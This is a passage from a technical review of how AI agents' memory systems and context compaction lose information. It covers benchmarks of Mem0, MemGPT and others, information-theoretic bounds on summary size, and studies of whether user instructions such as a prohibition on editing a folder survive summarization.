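MemGPT adds text to its working context or archival storage only when the agent decides to put it there. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a separate step on each new pair of messages. A model reads the pair along with a summary of the whole conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts,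 or do nothing.

Extracting facts from every exchange gives the developer's sentence a good chance of entering the store on the first day, but later updates and deletions could change or remove it. If she says on the second day that payments must work with the new library too, the model might delete the earlier prohibition as contradicted, although she may have meant that another team would do the conversion. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them, so they can still be checked.

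Chhikara and colleagues, who work for the company behind Mem0, tested it on ten long conversations about daily life, averaging 26,000 tokens each. They report that Mem0 scored 26% higher in relative terms than OpenAI's system and used more than 90% fewer tokens than rereading the full conversation. Mem0 did much worse in later tests on records of agents' work.

### Written, kept and retrieved

For stored text to influence a successor, the agent must write it, the store must keep it, and a search must retrieve it. Mao, Zhao and Penn (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, describe current systems in similar terms, as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The probability that an item arrives is the product of three probabilities:

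*P*(arrives) = *P*(written) × *P*(kept, if written) × *P*(retrieved, if kept)

Suppose users give an agent 100 instructions. The agent writes down 80 of them. Later updates delete or garble a tenth of those, which leaves 72. When an instruction becomes relevant, the search finds it three times out of four, so 54 reach the successor. No step loses more than a quarter of what it receives, but nearly half of the instructions are lost. Perfecting the weakest step would help most. Perfect retrieval would raise the total to 72, perfect writing to between 67 and 68, and perfect keeping to only 60.

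A prohibition is harder to deliver than a fact because it has to be in the context every time the agent might break it. If the agent has a reason to edit the payments folder five times, and each search independently has a 75% chance of finding the instruction, all five searches find it only 24% of the time. After including the chances that the instruction is written to memory and kept there, the probability that it is present all five times falls to about 17%. Similar searches tend to return similar results, so the true figure would lie between 17% and 54%.

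The designs distribute the risk differently:

| Where the sentence is | Written | Kept | Visible when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT, working context | If the model saves it | Until the model edits it out | Always |
| MemGPT, recall storage | Always | Always | If the model searches and finds it |
| Generative Agents, memory stream | Always | Always | If it scores high enough |
| Reflexion, stored lessons | If a reflection includes it | Until newer reflections replace it | Always |
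| Mem0, stored facts | If the model extracts it | Until the model changes or deletes it | If it resembles the query |

A system that stores everything has to search a large store, and one that always shows the model its memory has to keep that memory small. An agent with several layers, such as MemGPT with its working context and recall storage, has more than one chance to keep and use a piece of information. These chances aren't independent, though, because a model that fails to notice that a sentence matters is also unlikely to search for it.

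### Where the losses occur

In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the steps separately. They generated records of an agent moving through a simulated grid of rooms and asked questions whose answers depended on a few known turns in the record. A model answered each question from the original turns, then from the memory system's stored version of those turns, and finally from whatever the system retrieved on its own. The table shows the accuracy in each case.

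| Memory system | Original turns | Stored version | System's own retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

HippoRAG2 preserved about 80% of the achievable accuracy when it built its store and 57% of the remainder when it searched, for a total of 46%. MemoryBank lost more in storage, where it preserved 59%, than in retrieval, where it preserved 96%. These figures are approximate because a model can sometimes guess correctly without the evidence. The test also doesn't separate failing to write an item from damaging it later. Even with the original turns, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so some of the difficulty is unrelated to memory.

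On a larger set of 2,496 questions about real agents' records, Zhao and colleagues compared memory systems with giving the model the full record, all using Qwen3-32B. The model answered 52% of the questions correctly with the full record, 33% with MemGPT and 21% with Mem0. It answered 57% correctly with their own system, which stores causes and effects as a graph and can run keyword searches. They suggest that methods designed to remove redundancy from conversation also remove details that matter in agents' records, which contain little redundancy. The records averaged 57,000 tokens, and most were short enough for the model to read whole. In their synthetic tests, accuracy with the full record dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens.

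The format of the store largely determines which step fails. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a model's accuracy in normal use, when given the right stored items, and when given the original event. Retrieval caused 81% of the total loss in a system that searches stored passages, but only 6% in one that uses notes written by a model. With notes, nearly all of the loss came from writing or using them.

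Extraction can lose most of the material. At the hardest of the three difficulty levels in *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), the system under test missed 88% of the claims it should have captured, up from 58% at the easiest. It also stored more facts at the hardest level, an average of 20.7 against 9.1. It often created a new entry when it should have updated an old one, so a growing store can be a sign of poor memory.

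Retrieval can also miss an answer that the store contains. *MemAudit* (2026) compared the full contents of several stores with what normal retrieval returned, and found that relevant evidence was often stored but not retrieved. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example in which a user says that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contained enough information to recover this condition, but the search returned a vaguer memory, that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered that she might write from a distant resort. In *MemTrace* (2026), broad memories about a person or topic likewise outranked the specific one that would have answered the question.

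The payments instruction could fail in this way. A memory store might contain both "the user is careful about payments" and "do not touch the payments folder", and a successor that received only the general statement could decide a small, careful edit was acceptable.

Retrieval doesn't guarantee correct use, either. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors by three systems, including Mem0, came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The outcome therefore also depends on what the successor does with an instruction it has received. Mao and colleagues point out that these failures are hard to notice because extracted facts look well formed and answers read fluently whichever step went wrong.

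### When an agent can do without its memory

In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a memory component, keeping the main model fixed. On repairs to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% of tasks with or without rolling summaries. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell by one percentage point, and that of the weaker GPT-OSS-120B fell by about three. In customer service conversations, summaries raised Haiku's success rate from 50.0% to 58.7%. On web tasks, a structured summary raised it from 34.3% to 38.6%.

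Like Salle and colleagues, they attribute the difference to whether an agent can recover information from its files or the information exists only in the conversation. The customer service result needs some caution, because Haiku's score without memory varied between runs. In a second comparison on the same 288 tasks it scored 57.6%, which differed from its first score by almost as much as the summaries appeared to help.

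An average score on coding tasks can hide the loss of an instruction. A benchmark that checks whether the software works will not detect an edit to a forbidden folder if the edit makes the tests pass. Xu and colleagues built a test closer to the developer's case. They took software bugs, identified facts that an agent could not find by searching the code, and kept only cases where at least two such facts mattered to the answer. With up to 500,000 tokens of surrounding text, a model without memory answered 20% of the questions correctly. A-Mem, which links and revises its notes, raised that to 75%, while LightMem scored lower than the model without memory.

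### Collapse when a model rewrites the whole memory

Some systems store lessons in a single document and have a model rewrite all of it after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed one such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any accumulated memory.

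They call this context collapse. A single rewrite removed material accumulated over sixty steps, which a measure of gradual loss per update would not have predicted. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often such collapses occur. Cim and colleagues found that models wrote session summaries of a fairly typical length however much input they received, and this tendency likely contributed to the collapse, since shortening a document that has grown far beyond that length means cutting much of it.

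Zhang, Hu and colleagues also describe a slower tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated revision favors short, generic instructions. In an earlier study they cite, a method for improving prompts kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which leaves out anything specific to the software.

Their alternative, ACE, stores lessons as separate numbered items with counts of how often each proved helpful or harmful. A model proposes new items or changes, and an ordinary program merges them, so no step rewrites the whole document. In their tests, ACE outperformed strong alternatives on agent tasks by an average of 10.6%. This design makes a sudden collapse much less likely, but the items can still be wrong.

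### Lessons that become too general

Reflexion's lessons apply to the task that produced them, but many later systems carry lessons over to new tasks and keep revising them as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how this revision affects the lessons when the experience is sound.

In their clearest test, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update a written memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the model solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles with that memory in its context. Other passages in the paper put the failure rate at 46% or 54%, but by any of these figures the model failed about half the puzzles it had solved without memory. When the model wrote its memory from all the solutions at once, it still solved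 every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. The solutions were identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the model updated its memory.

The researchers also let four newer models manage their own memory in OpenCode, with full freedom to revise and delete entries. Accuracy on the puzzles changed as follows:

| Model | No memory | Highest point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
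| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some of the decline from the peak is expected, because the best of many noisy measurements overstates the true peak. Comparing against no memory avoids that problem. In that comparison, two models ended below their starting level, GLM 5.2 returned to it, and Sonnet 5 stayed above it. Each of seven memory frameworks, including Letta, Mem0 and ACE, declined from its peak in at least one setting.

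Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could do during each update. Accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when the model could add entries but not change old ones, and 64.0% when it could also delete entries. It reached 70.0% when the model could add entries without seeing the existing memory. Keeping the original records without summarizing them gave 76.6%. The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging step, but in these results, hiding the old memory raised accuracy more than preventing changes to it did. Earlier conclusions apparently distort how a model interprets new evidence, even when it can't edit them.

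The original records also did well in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with logs of past attempts in its context, and 65% and 58% with two systems that condense such logs into lessons. Condensed lessons sometimes did better, as on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, where ACE beat every version of the logs by four points or more. Logs also grow without limit, so an agent that runs for months can't rely on them alone.

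The researchers found that lessons go wrong in three ways. A model may combine experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or, after seeing many similar cases, write a lesson that fits only those cases. Dropped conditions matter most for an instruction like the developer's. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a memory that the model kept rewriting collected over-general lessons at about five times the rate of a memory written afresh for each task, as judged by another model.

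In *GEPA-Curator* (2026), an agent failed two web tasks that were close to impossible because they didn't specify where to look. The resulting lesson was to browse every folder by hand whenever a search returned nothing. On a different, solvable task, the agent followed the lesson and used all 30 of its allowed actions without reaching the file it needed. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game whose horizontal control reverses from one level to the next. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the direction from level four into level five, where it was wrong. The agent's note was correct for level four, and nothing in that level's record could have shown that it would be wrong in the next.

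*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory, and one that grows with an agent's lifetime. For example, an agent that has wrongly noted that a tool never works will stop trying it, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct the note.

Repeated use makes a memory more likely to be kept. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories through one ALFWorld run. A note about using a desk lamp gained support each time it helped with another object, and became a general method. A record of moving a remote control at first included its destination, then shrank to an entry in a list of finished tasks, and finally its details disappeared from the memory. The developer's instruction is more like the record than the note, because she gives it once and an agent that obeys it produces no new events to confirm it.

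Abstracting the instruction could weaken it, as summarizing can, or make it too broad. A lesson such as "do not modify folders without permission" would stop the agent from doing the rest of its job. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), broad lessons did more damage than specific ones on cases that only looked similar and on tasks the agent had already solved.

Specific procedures have a different weakness, which is that an agent can apply them to the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science task that an agent solved without memory. An agent with a store of exact procedures retrieved one for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it word for word, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Linking each procedure to the case it should not be confused with raised the average score on the benchmark from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. In three tasks with this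 kind of trap, the search returned the warning every time, but the agent's success still depended on whether the model followed it.

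## How much exact information a summary can hold

A better prompt or model can make a summary lose less, but only up to a point. To answer exact questions about a long history, a successor needs a minimum number of bits from its predecessor. With fewer, it will get some answers wrong whatever method the compactor uses. Real summaries also lose details they had plenty of room for, so it helps to know both the minimum and how far above it current compactors operate.

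### Writing before the question arrives

Suppose the developer's agent checks 1,000 files in the shop's code, each of which passes or fails, and the results appear only in the conversation. The successor may need the result for any of these files, and the compactor can't predict which, so the summary must hold all 1,000 results, which takes 1,000 bits. With fewer bits, at least two different sets of results would lead to the same summary, and the successor would be wrong about some file in one of the two cases. If the compactor could predict which one file the successor would need, a single bit would be enough.

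The figure of 1,000 bits assumes that any pattern of results can occur. If exactly ten files fail, the compactor can identify those ten, which takes about 78 bits in the most efficient code. Predictable content therefore takes much less space than commit identifiers, measurements and arbitrary settings.

A limit of this kind forces a compactor to drop some information, but what it drops depends on the compactor. The developer's sentence about the payments folder is only 32 characters long, so the limit doesn't require dropping it.

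### Selecting items and generating a message

Tirmazi and colleagues build a formal theory from this kind of argument. They describe two games, one for compactors that select parts of the history and one for compactors that generate new text. In both, the compactor plays against an adversary that represents whatever the successor will need to know.

In the Context Selection Game, the adversary chooses a set of items, such as error messages, design decisions or instructions, and gives each a size. The compactor keeps a subset whose total size is within a budget *B*. Then a question arrives, and the compactor receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the kept items answer it. Its error is 1 minus the score.

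In the Context Generation Game, a function called the condenser can write any message of up to *B* symbols, and a second function, the interpreter, answers the question from that message alone. When a harness uses summaries, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the successor's later call that reads it.

In the theory, the history and question can be chosen in two ways. They can come from a known probability distribution, in which case the compactor has to do well on average. Or an adversary who can't see the message can pick the worst possible history and question. A compactor that does badly on a rare question can do well on average and still fail against the adversary.

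Tirmazi and colleagues' main result links compaction to an older problem in computer science. Alice holds some data, and Bob holds a question that Alice can't see. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob answers. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level. The result is that this length equals the smallest budget with which a generating compactor can keep its error below the same level. In the proof, Alice's rule for writing her message is a condenser and Bob's rule for answering is an interpreter, so every compactor is also a communication method with the same length and error, and vice versa.

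Known results about Alice and Bob therefore apply directly to agents. A lower bound holds for every successor, however capable its model, because reasoning cannot recover information it never received. An upper bound is less useful in practice because it guarantees only that some method works within the budget, and a language model may be unable to carry out that method.

Selecting can take more space than generating. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this with a list of *n* possible items that both sides know, where the question is which of them the history contains. A generating compactor can send one bit per item on the list, *n* bits in total. A selecting compactor has to send the items themselves, and each takes log₂ *n* bits. For a list of 1,024 items, the generating compactor's budget is 1,024 bits and the selecting compactor's is 10,240 bits.

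A selecting compactor needs room for every item, even if it can leave some out and let the reader infer them. There are exactly as many possible histories as there are subsets to keep, and each subset must stand for a different history, so the compactor has to use every subset, including the complete list. It can keep the complete list only when the history contained every item, and then it needs room for all of them.

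An agent converting 1,024 files could use the more compact method by writing a row of zeros and ones, one for each file in alphabetical order. The successor can list the files itself, so the summary doesn't need their names, but a model may well lose its place in a row that long. The proof also covers only this question, with no errors allowed, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open which other questions show a similar gap.

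### Remembering which items are in a set

Agents often need to know whether they have seen something before, such as whether the code uses a function that a library's authors have withdrawn. Answering exactly for any possible item takes a lot of space, but an occasional false "yes" may be acceptable. A method that recognizes every item in a set of *N* items and wrongly accepts at most a fraction *ε* of other items needs at least *N* log₂(1/*ε*) bits in the worst case.

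A Bloom filter comes within a factor of about 1.44 of that limit. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. Several fixed formulas, called hash functions, turn each item's text into positions in the row, and the program sets those positions to one. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again and checks whether they are all ones. Items in the set always pass, and any other item passes only if items in the set happen to have set all of its positions to one.

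For 15,000 items and a false positive rate of 1%, the filter needs:

1.44 × log₂(100) ≈ 9.6 bits per item

15,000 × 9.6 ≈ 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes

No method can use less than about 12.5 kilobytes. The 15,000 web addresses in the test described below take up 910 kilobytes in full. The filter is about fifty times smaller, but nobody can read the addresses back out of it.

A slightly different question can require much more space. Tirmazi and colleagues consider an agent that has recorded the outside packages a project depends on, and a user who asks whether any of them appear in a list of packages with known security flaws. Suppose the list has 100 packages and the project uses none of them. A filter with a 1% false positive rate gives at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that to 1% takes about 19 bits per dependency, or about 29 if the list has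 10,000 packages. If the user could name any possible package, the filter would need about as much space as the dependencies written out in full.

### A test of Anthropic's compaction service

Because the best possible budget for this task is known, Tirmazi and colleagues could measure how close a working compactor comes to it. They tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, they sampled 15,000 addresses at random from a public dataset of malicious and ordinary web addresses and put them into the conversation, which took about 500,000 tokens. The prompt told the model that it would later have to say whether given strings were on the list, and invited it to use whatever representation would work best. After compaction, they asked 200 questions, each in a separate request with only the summary as context. Half were about addresses on the list and half about other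 addresses from the same dataset.

The model wrote summaries of about 1,800 characters, or 14 kilobits. Its error rates in three runs were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%. With 200 questions, guessing at random would typically give an error rate within three or four percentage points of 50%, so these results are hard to tell apart from guessing. With the full list in its context and no compaction, the model was wrong 2% of the time, so the errors came from the compaction.

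A Bloom filter of the same size would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the best possible method about a quarter. The summaries were therefore far too short for accurate answers, but better answers were possible even at that size. The prompt set no limit on length. The outcome fits Cim and colleagues' results on summary length.

The summaries described the addresses in general terms, as a mixture of phishing pages, malware downloads, well-known sites and pages about Montreal and hockey. The model planned to answer by judging whether an address looked like it belonged on the list. This couldn't work because the listed and unlisted addresses came from the same dataset and had the same general character. In one run the model answered no almost every time and missed 97% of the listed addresses. In another it missed 63% of the listed addresses and wrongly accepted 48% of the unlisted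 ones.

Conditions were favorable in some ways, because the model could prepare for a known kind of question and web addresses share patterns that a good code could exploit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prose, however, because it counts eight bits per character, all of which a filter can use, while English text carries much less information. Tirmazi and colleagues tested one service with one model on one task, and they note that other models, prompts or versions may do better. They suggest that the harness keep a filter outside the context for the model to query. A harness that can do that can also keep the list in a file and search it, which gives exact answers.

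### Exact values and gist

A successor often doesn't need exact answers. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how many bits are enough when some error is acceptable. The rate is the size of the record, and the distortion measures how bad the errors are when a reader relies on it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) applies the theory to agents' memory and defines the best compactor as the one with the lowest expected loss on later questions within a size limit.

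Suppose an agent has taken 2,000 unrelated measurements, evenly spread between 0.0 and 99.9, and the successor knows their order. The space they need depends on what the successor has to do with them:

| What the successor must be able to state | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Every value to one decimal place | about 20,000 |
| Every value to the nearest ten | about 6,600 |
| Whether each value is above or below 50 | 2,000 |
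| The average, to one decimal place | about 10 |

A summary that gives the average and mentions a few outliers can be useful and still contain almost no information about any particular measurement. Colaco and Lahjouji likewise contrast exact retrieval, which compresses poorly because the answers carry many bits, with the gist of repetitive prose, which compresses well.

They also derive a lower bound on the chance of error:

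*P*(error) ≥ (*H* − *B* − 1) / log₂ *K*

In this bound, *H* is the unpredictability of the answer in bits, *B* is the summary's budget in bits, and *K* is the number of possible answers. A random commit identifier of 40 hexadecimal digits has 160 bits. If the summary has room for only 80, the bound implies that the successor must be wrong at least 49% of the time. The bound is loose here, because the successor would have to guess the other 80 bits and would be wrong very close to 100% of the time. A description is still useful when half of it is lost, but an exact value like this identifier becomes worthless.

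Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question in advance adds as many bits to a summary as it takes to specify the question. Their estimate is too low when the facts are unrelated. It takes ten bits to say which of 1,000 files a question is about, so by their estimate 11 bits would be enough to answer it. But by the argument about the 1,000 checks, the summary needs 1,000 bits. The method of Tirmazi and colleagues gives the correct figure.

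A summary doesn't need to include facts that the model learned in training. If a database uses its standard port, the successor will probably assume that port anyway. An unusual port has to be written down, and it is easy to overlook because it is a single number in a long history.

A compactor cannot calculate the expected loss while it writes, so a language model uses its own judgment of what seems important instead. Because the expected loss is an average, a fact that matters in one session out of a hundred carries little weight unless the designer counts a mistake about it as much worse than an ordinary error.

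### How many facts survive

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured recall using made-up pharmacology facts, each giving a numerical value for one compound's effect on one target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts in its context, which filled 97.5% of the window. The researchers then had the model shorten 2,000 facts, about 111,000 characters, to about 3,000 characters. When asked for 20 of the values, it gave the right one for 40% and said it didn't have the information for the rest. In the test of Anthropic's service, the model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't say it lacked the information.

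The 40% figure is uncertain because it rests on eight correct answers out of 20 in one run, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. It also seems too high for the space available. Even a bare list of compound number, target number and value takes about ten characters per fact, so 3,000 characters hold about 300 facts, or 15% of the total. A model that kept 15% of the facts would get eight or more of the 20 questions right less than 1% of the time. Either the summary used an unusually compact code or the questions happened to be about facts it contained.

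Zahn and Chana also tested four models at lower compression ratios. The table shows the share of questions each answered correctly:

| Compression | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2× | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5× | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10× | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20× | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The zeros for Sonnet 4.5 conflict with its 40% at a much higher ratio in the first test. GPT-5.4 did better at 5× than at 2×, which suggests considerable noise. The general pattern is still clear, since no model recalled more than 15% of the facts by 10×. Real coding sessions are often compacted by more than 10×.

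Zahn and Chana attribute the loss to storing facts as prose and propose a database of separate facts instead. The results at 2× compression point to a further cause. The facts are repetitive sentences that differ only in a few names and numbers, so a model could halve the text by cutting the repeated words and lose nothing. Yet Opus lost 20% of the answers at that ratio, and the other models lost between 75% and 100%. Since the summaries could have held every fact, the loss must come from how the models write summaries or read them afterwards.

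An experiment in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) makes the same point with much less information. A coding agent read a file of ten made-up operational facts, including a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, and the researchers immediately deleted the file. In the runs without the paper's memory system, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten, after one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought them back into its context. Ten short facts fit in a few lines, so the compactor must have dropped them all because they seemed irrelevant to the work.

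### File names, failed attempts and reasons

Summaries can hold exact identifiers well when the prompt has a section for them. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries written for OpenClaw, an agent whose prompt has such a section. More than half of the 26,881 entries were in it. They used a separate model to judge whether each entry had a source in the tool results or the previous summary. 3.4% of the identifiers had no source, compared with 21% of the decisions and 67.7% of the open to-dos.

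These figures measure whether the contents of a summary have a source, so a summary could score perfectly while leaving out most of the identifiers in the history. They also overstate how much the models invent, because the judge missed some real sources and the user's original request didn't count as a source. A to-do that merely restated the request could therefore count as unsupported. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 21% suggests that models copy names more faithfully than they report decisions. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected, 18 ask for decisions, the less reliable material.

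Unsupported entries in a summary can cause an agent to fail. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 the agent was following a specific entry in the summary. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a plan to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. When Min and Chen automatically deleted entries without a source, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

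Failed attempts are harder to preserve because they often leave no trace in the files. If the developer's agent tries a connection setting on the second day, sees the shop crash and changes the setting back, the code is the same as before, and only the conversation records the failure. An agent that doesn't receive this information can repeat the experiment, wasting time and possibly crashing the shop again.

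Designers disagree about whether failed attempts are worth the space in a summary. *AutoCompact* (2026), which trains a coding agent to compact its own context, lists failed attempts, exploratory hypotheses and detailed tool outputs as material that becomes stale when the agent moves to the next stage. But in *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) name rejected alternatives, earlier decisions and unresolved next steps as the main things a summary has to carry when the files already hold the finished work.

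They reached that view by testing how much a summary adds to the files. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had one of twelve models reduce the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent then continued from that summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best compactor, Claude Opus 5. For the coding tasks, they also ran the agent with no record of the earlier work, either from the original files or from the files as the first instance had left them. The summary figures below are averages over all twelve compactors:

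| Progress when the history was cut | Original files, no record | Files as left, no record | Files as left, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Early in a coding task, the summary gave the agent no advantage over reading the half-finished files, but later it added about 14 percentage points. The gain must come from information the files don't show, plausibly earlier decisions and rejected alternatives. Chen and colleagues didn't test these separately, so the result doesn't show how many reasons or failed attempts the summaries kept.

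When the evidence existed only in the conversation, summaries did worse as the work went on. The agent finished 52.9% of web research tasks after an early compaction and 34.6% after a late one. Among failed runs, the agent repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary left out something critical. Some summaries also presented tentative evidence as a settled conclusion, which was more common in runs where the agent stopped early with a wrong result.

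The overall drop from 100% to 56.7% exaggerates the harm, though. The test included only tasks that had succeeded three times in a row, and the agent could take only as many further steps as the successful run had used. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes need a few more. The coding histories were also short, averaging only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before the cut, so a 10% summary had room for little more than a few paragraphs.

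A prose summary may lose reasons more than other information. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) argue in *Beyond Compaction* that the original history shows how a tool's output led to a decision and the decision to an action, and that a summary collapses this chain into narrative. They don't measure the loss, and they propose a competing method that removes finished work without summarizing it. Losing the reason can matter as much as losing the decision. If a successor learns that the team chose a slower library but not that the faster one corrupted orders, it can't judge when it would be safe to reconsider.

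An agent can recover details that remain in files if it goes back to look. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that an agent running Kimi K2.7 reread files 10.9 times per task while fixing software bugs without compaction. Methods that cut old tool output and left a visible gap added 3.8 to 5.0 rereads per task, while summarization added only 2.35. The paper attributes the smaller increase to plausible paraphrases, which discourage the agent from checking the original. A good summary would also reduce the need to check, so the count alone doesn't show that the agent was missing anything. But if a fluent summary contains a wrong value, the agent has no sign that it should check the file.

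### What the theorems leave out

The equivalence with one-way communication assumes that the interpreter receives only the message and the question. A coding agent can also read files and search logs, so the lower bounds apply only to information it can't get elsewhere. The bounds cover only the number of bits, not computation. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model can reliably decode a dense representation such as a Bloom filter placed in its context.

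The theorem also doesn't cover an adversary who reads the message before choosing the question. Agents come close to this case because a successor's next action depends on the summary it has just read. If the summary lists the payments folder as unconverted, the successor will probably open it. The summary then makes the missing prohibition more likely to matter, an effect that neither kind of question in the theory captures.

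Most importantly for a lineage, the theory describes only a single compaction. In the coding sessions analyzed in *TraceLab* (2026), 9.7% had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7. A later compaction can't restore what an earlier one dropped, so the minimum for one round also applies to any longer series. But the theory doesn't show how quickly errors grow from one round to the next, which Tirmazi and colleagues list as an open problem.

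## Which instructions survive a summary and which are dropped

The developer's sentence about the payments folder fits easily into any summary, so we can't predict from space limits whether a compactor will keep it. Two studies from 2026 found very different survival rates for such instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted instructions in long histories and found that compactors kept 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues took instructions that real users had given to coding agents and found that 81% survived the next summary. The studies used different histories, models and kinds of instruction, and these differences explain most of the gap.

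### Planting instructions in long histories

Wang and colleagues study side constraints, which are user instructions about how an agent should carry out a task that keep applying to later steps. Removing one leaves the goal unchanged. If a user asks an agent to email Sarah that she will be late, and to show her every draft before sending anything, the goal is to tell Sarah and the side constraint is to show the drafts. The researchers wrote 15 side constraints, three of each of five types:

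| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may read, reveal or store | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Reply only in bullet points |

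The CONPACT test suite inserts one constraint into a history of about 100,000 tokens, roughly 80% of a 128,000-token window. The histories come from three sources. Each chat history joins about 128 public ChatGPT conversations on similar topics. Each tool-use history joins about seven recorded sessions of the Hermes agent. Each research history is a single web research session that starts from one user message and runs without further input. The researchers tested each compactor on 750 cases per source, combining 50 histories with 15 constraints. They put the constraint in the first user message, except when they were testing its position.

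After each compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the result still contained the constraint as an instruction. A paraphrase counted, but a vague resemblance didn't. A human annotator who couldn't see GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with it in all 50 cases they checked, and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed in 98.5% of 1,985 cases, so judging errors are unlikely to have distorted the results much. The table shows the share of constraints that survived.

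| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
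| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These 24 figures average 17%, but few of the compactors came close to that. The four open-weight rows that use a language model average 9%, GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, and the two methods that write no summary kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were more than twice as long, at 220,000 tokens. The researchers ran it on only 300 cases per source because of the expense.

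### What the compactor's prompt can do

The Anthropic prompt is an instruction to include anything that would help the work continue, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The Pi prompt, which the OpenClaw agent uses, specifies seven fixed sections, including one for constraints and preferences. Switching gpt-oss-120b to the Pi prompt raised retention by an average of 14.5 percentage points on the tool-use and research histories.

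On the chats, the Pi prompt didn't help, and with GPT-5.4-mini it lowered retention from 28.3% to 6.7%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A model filling in a short list of constraints from more than a hundred conversations may pick constraints from the latest conversations, or treat none as applying to the whole session.

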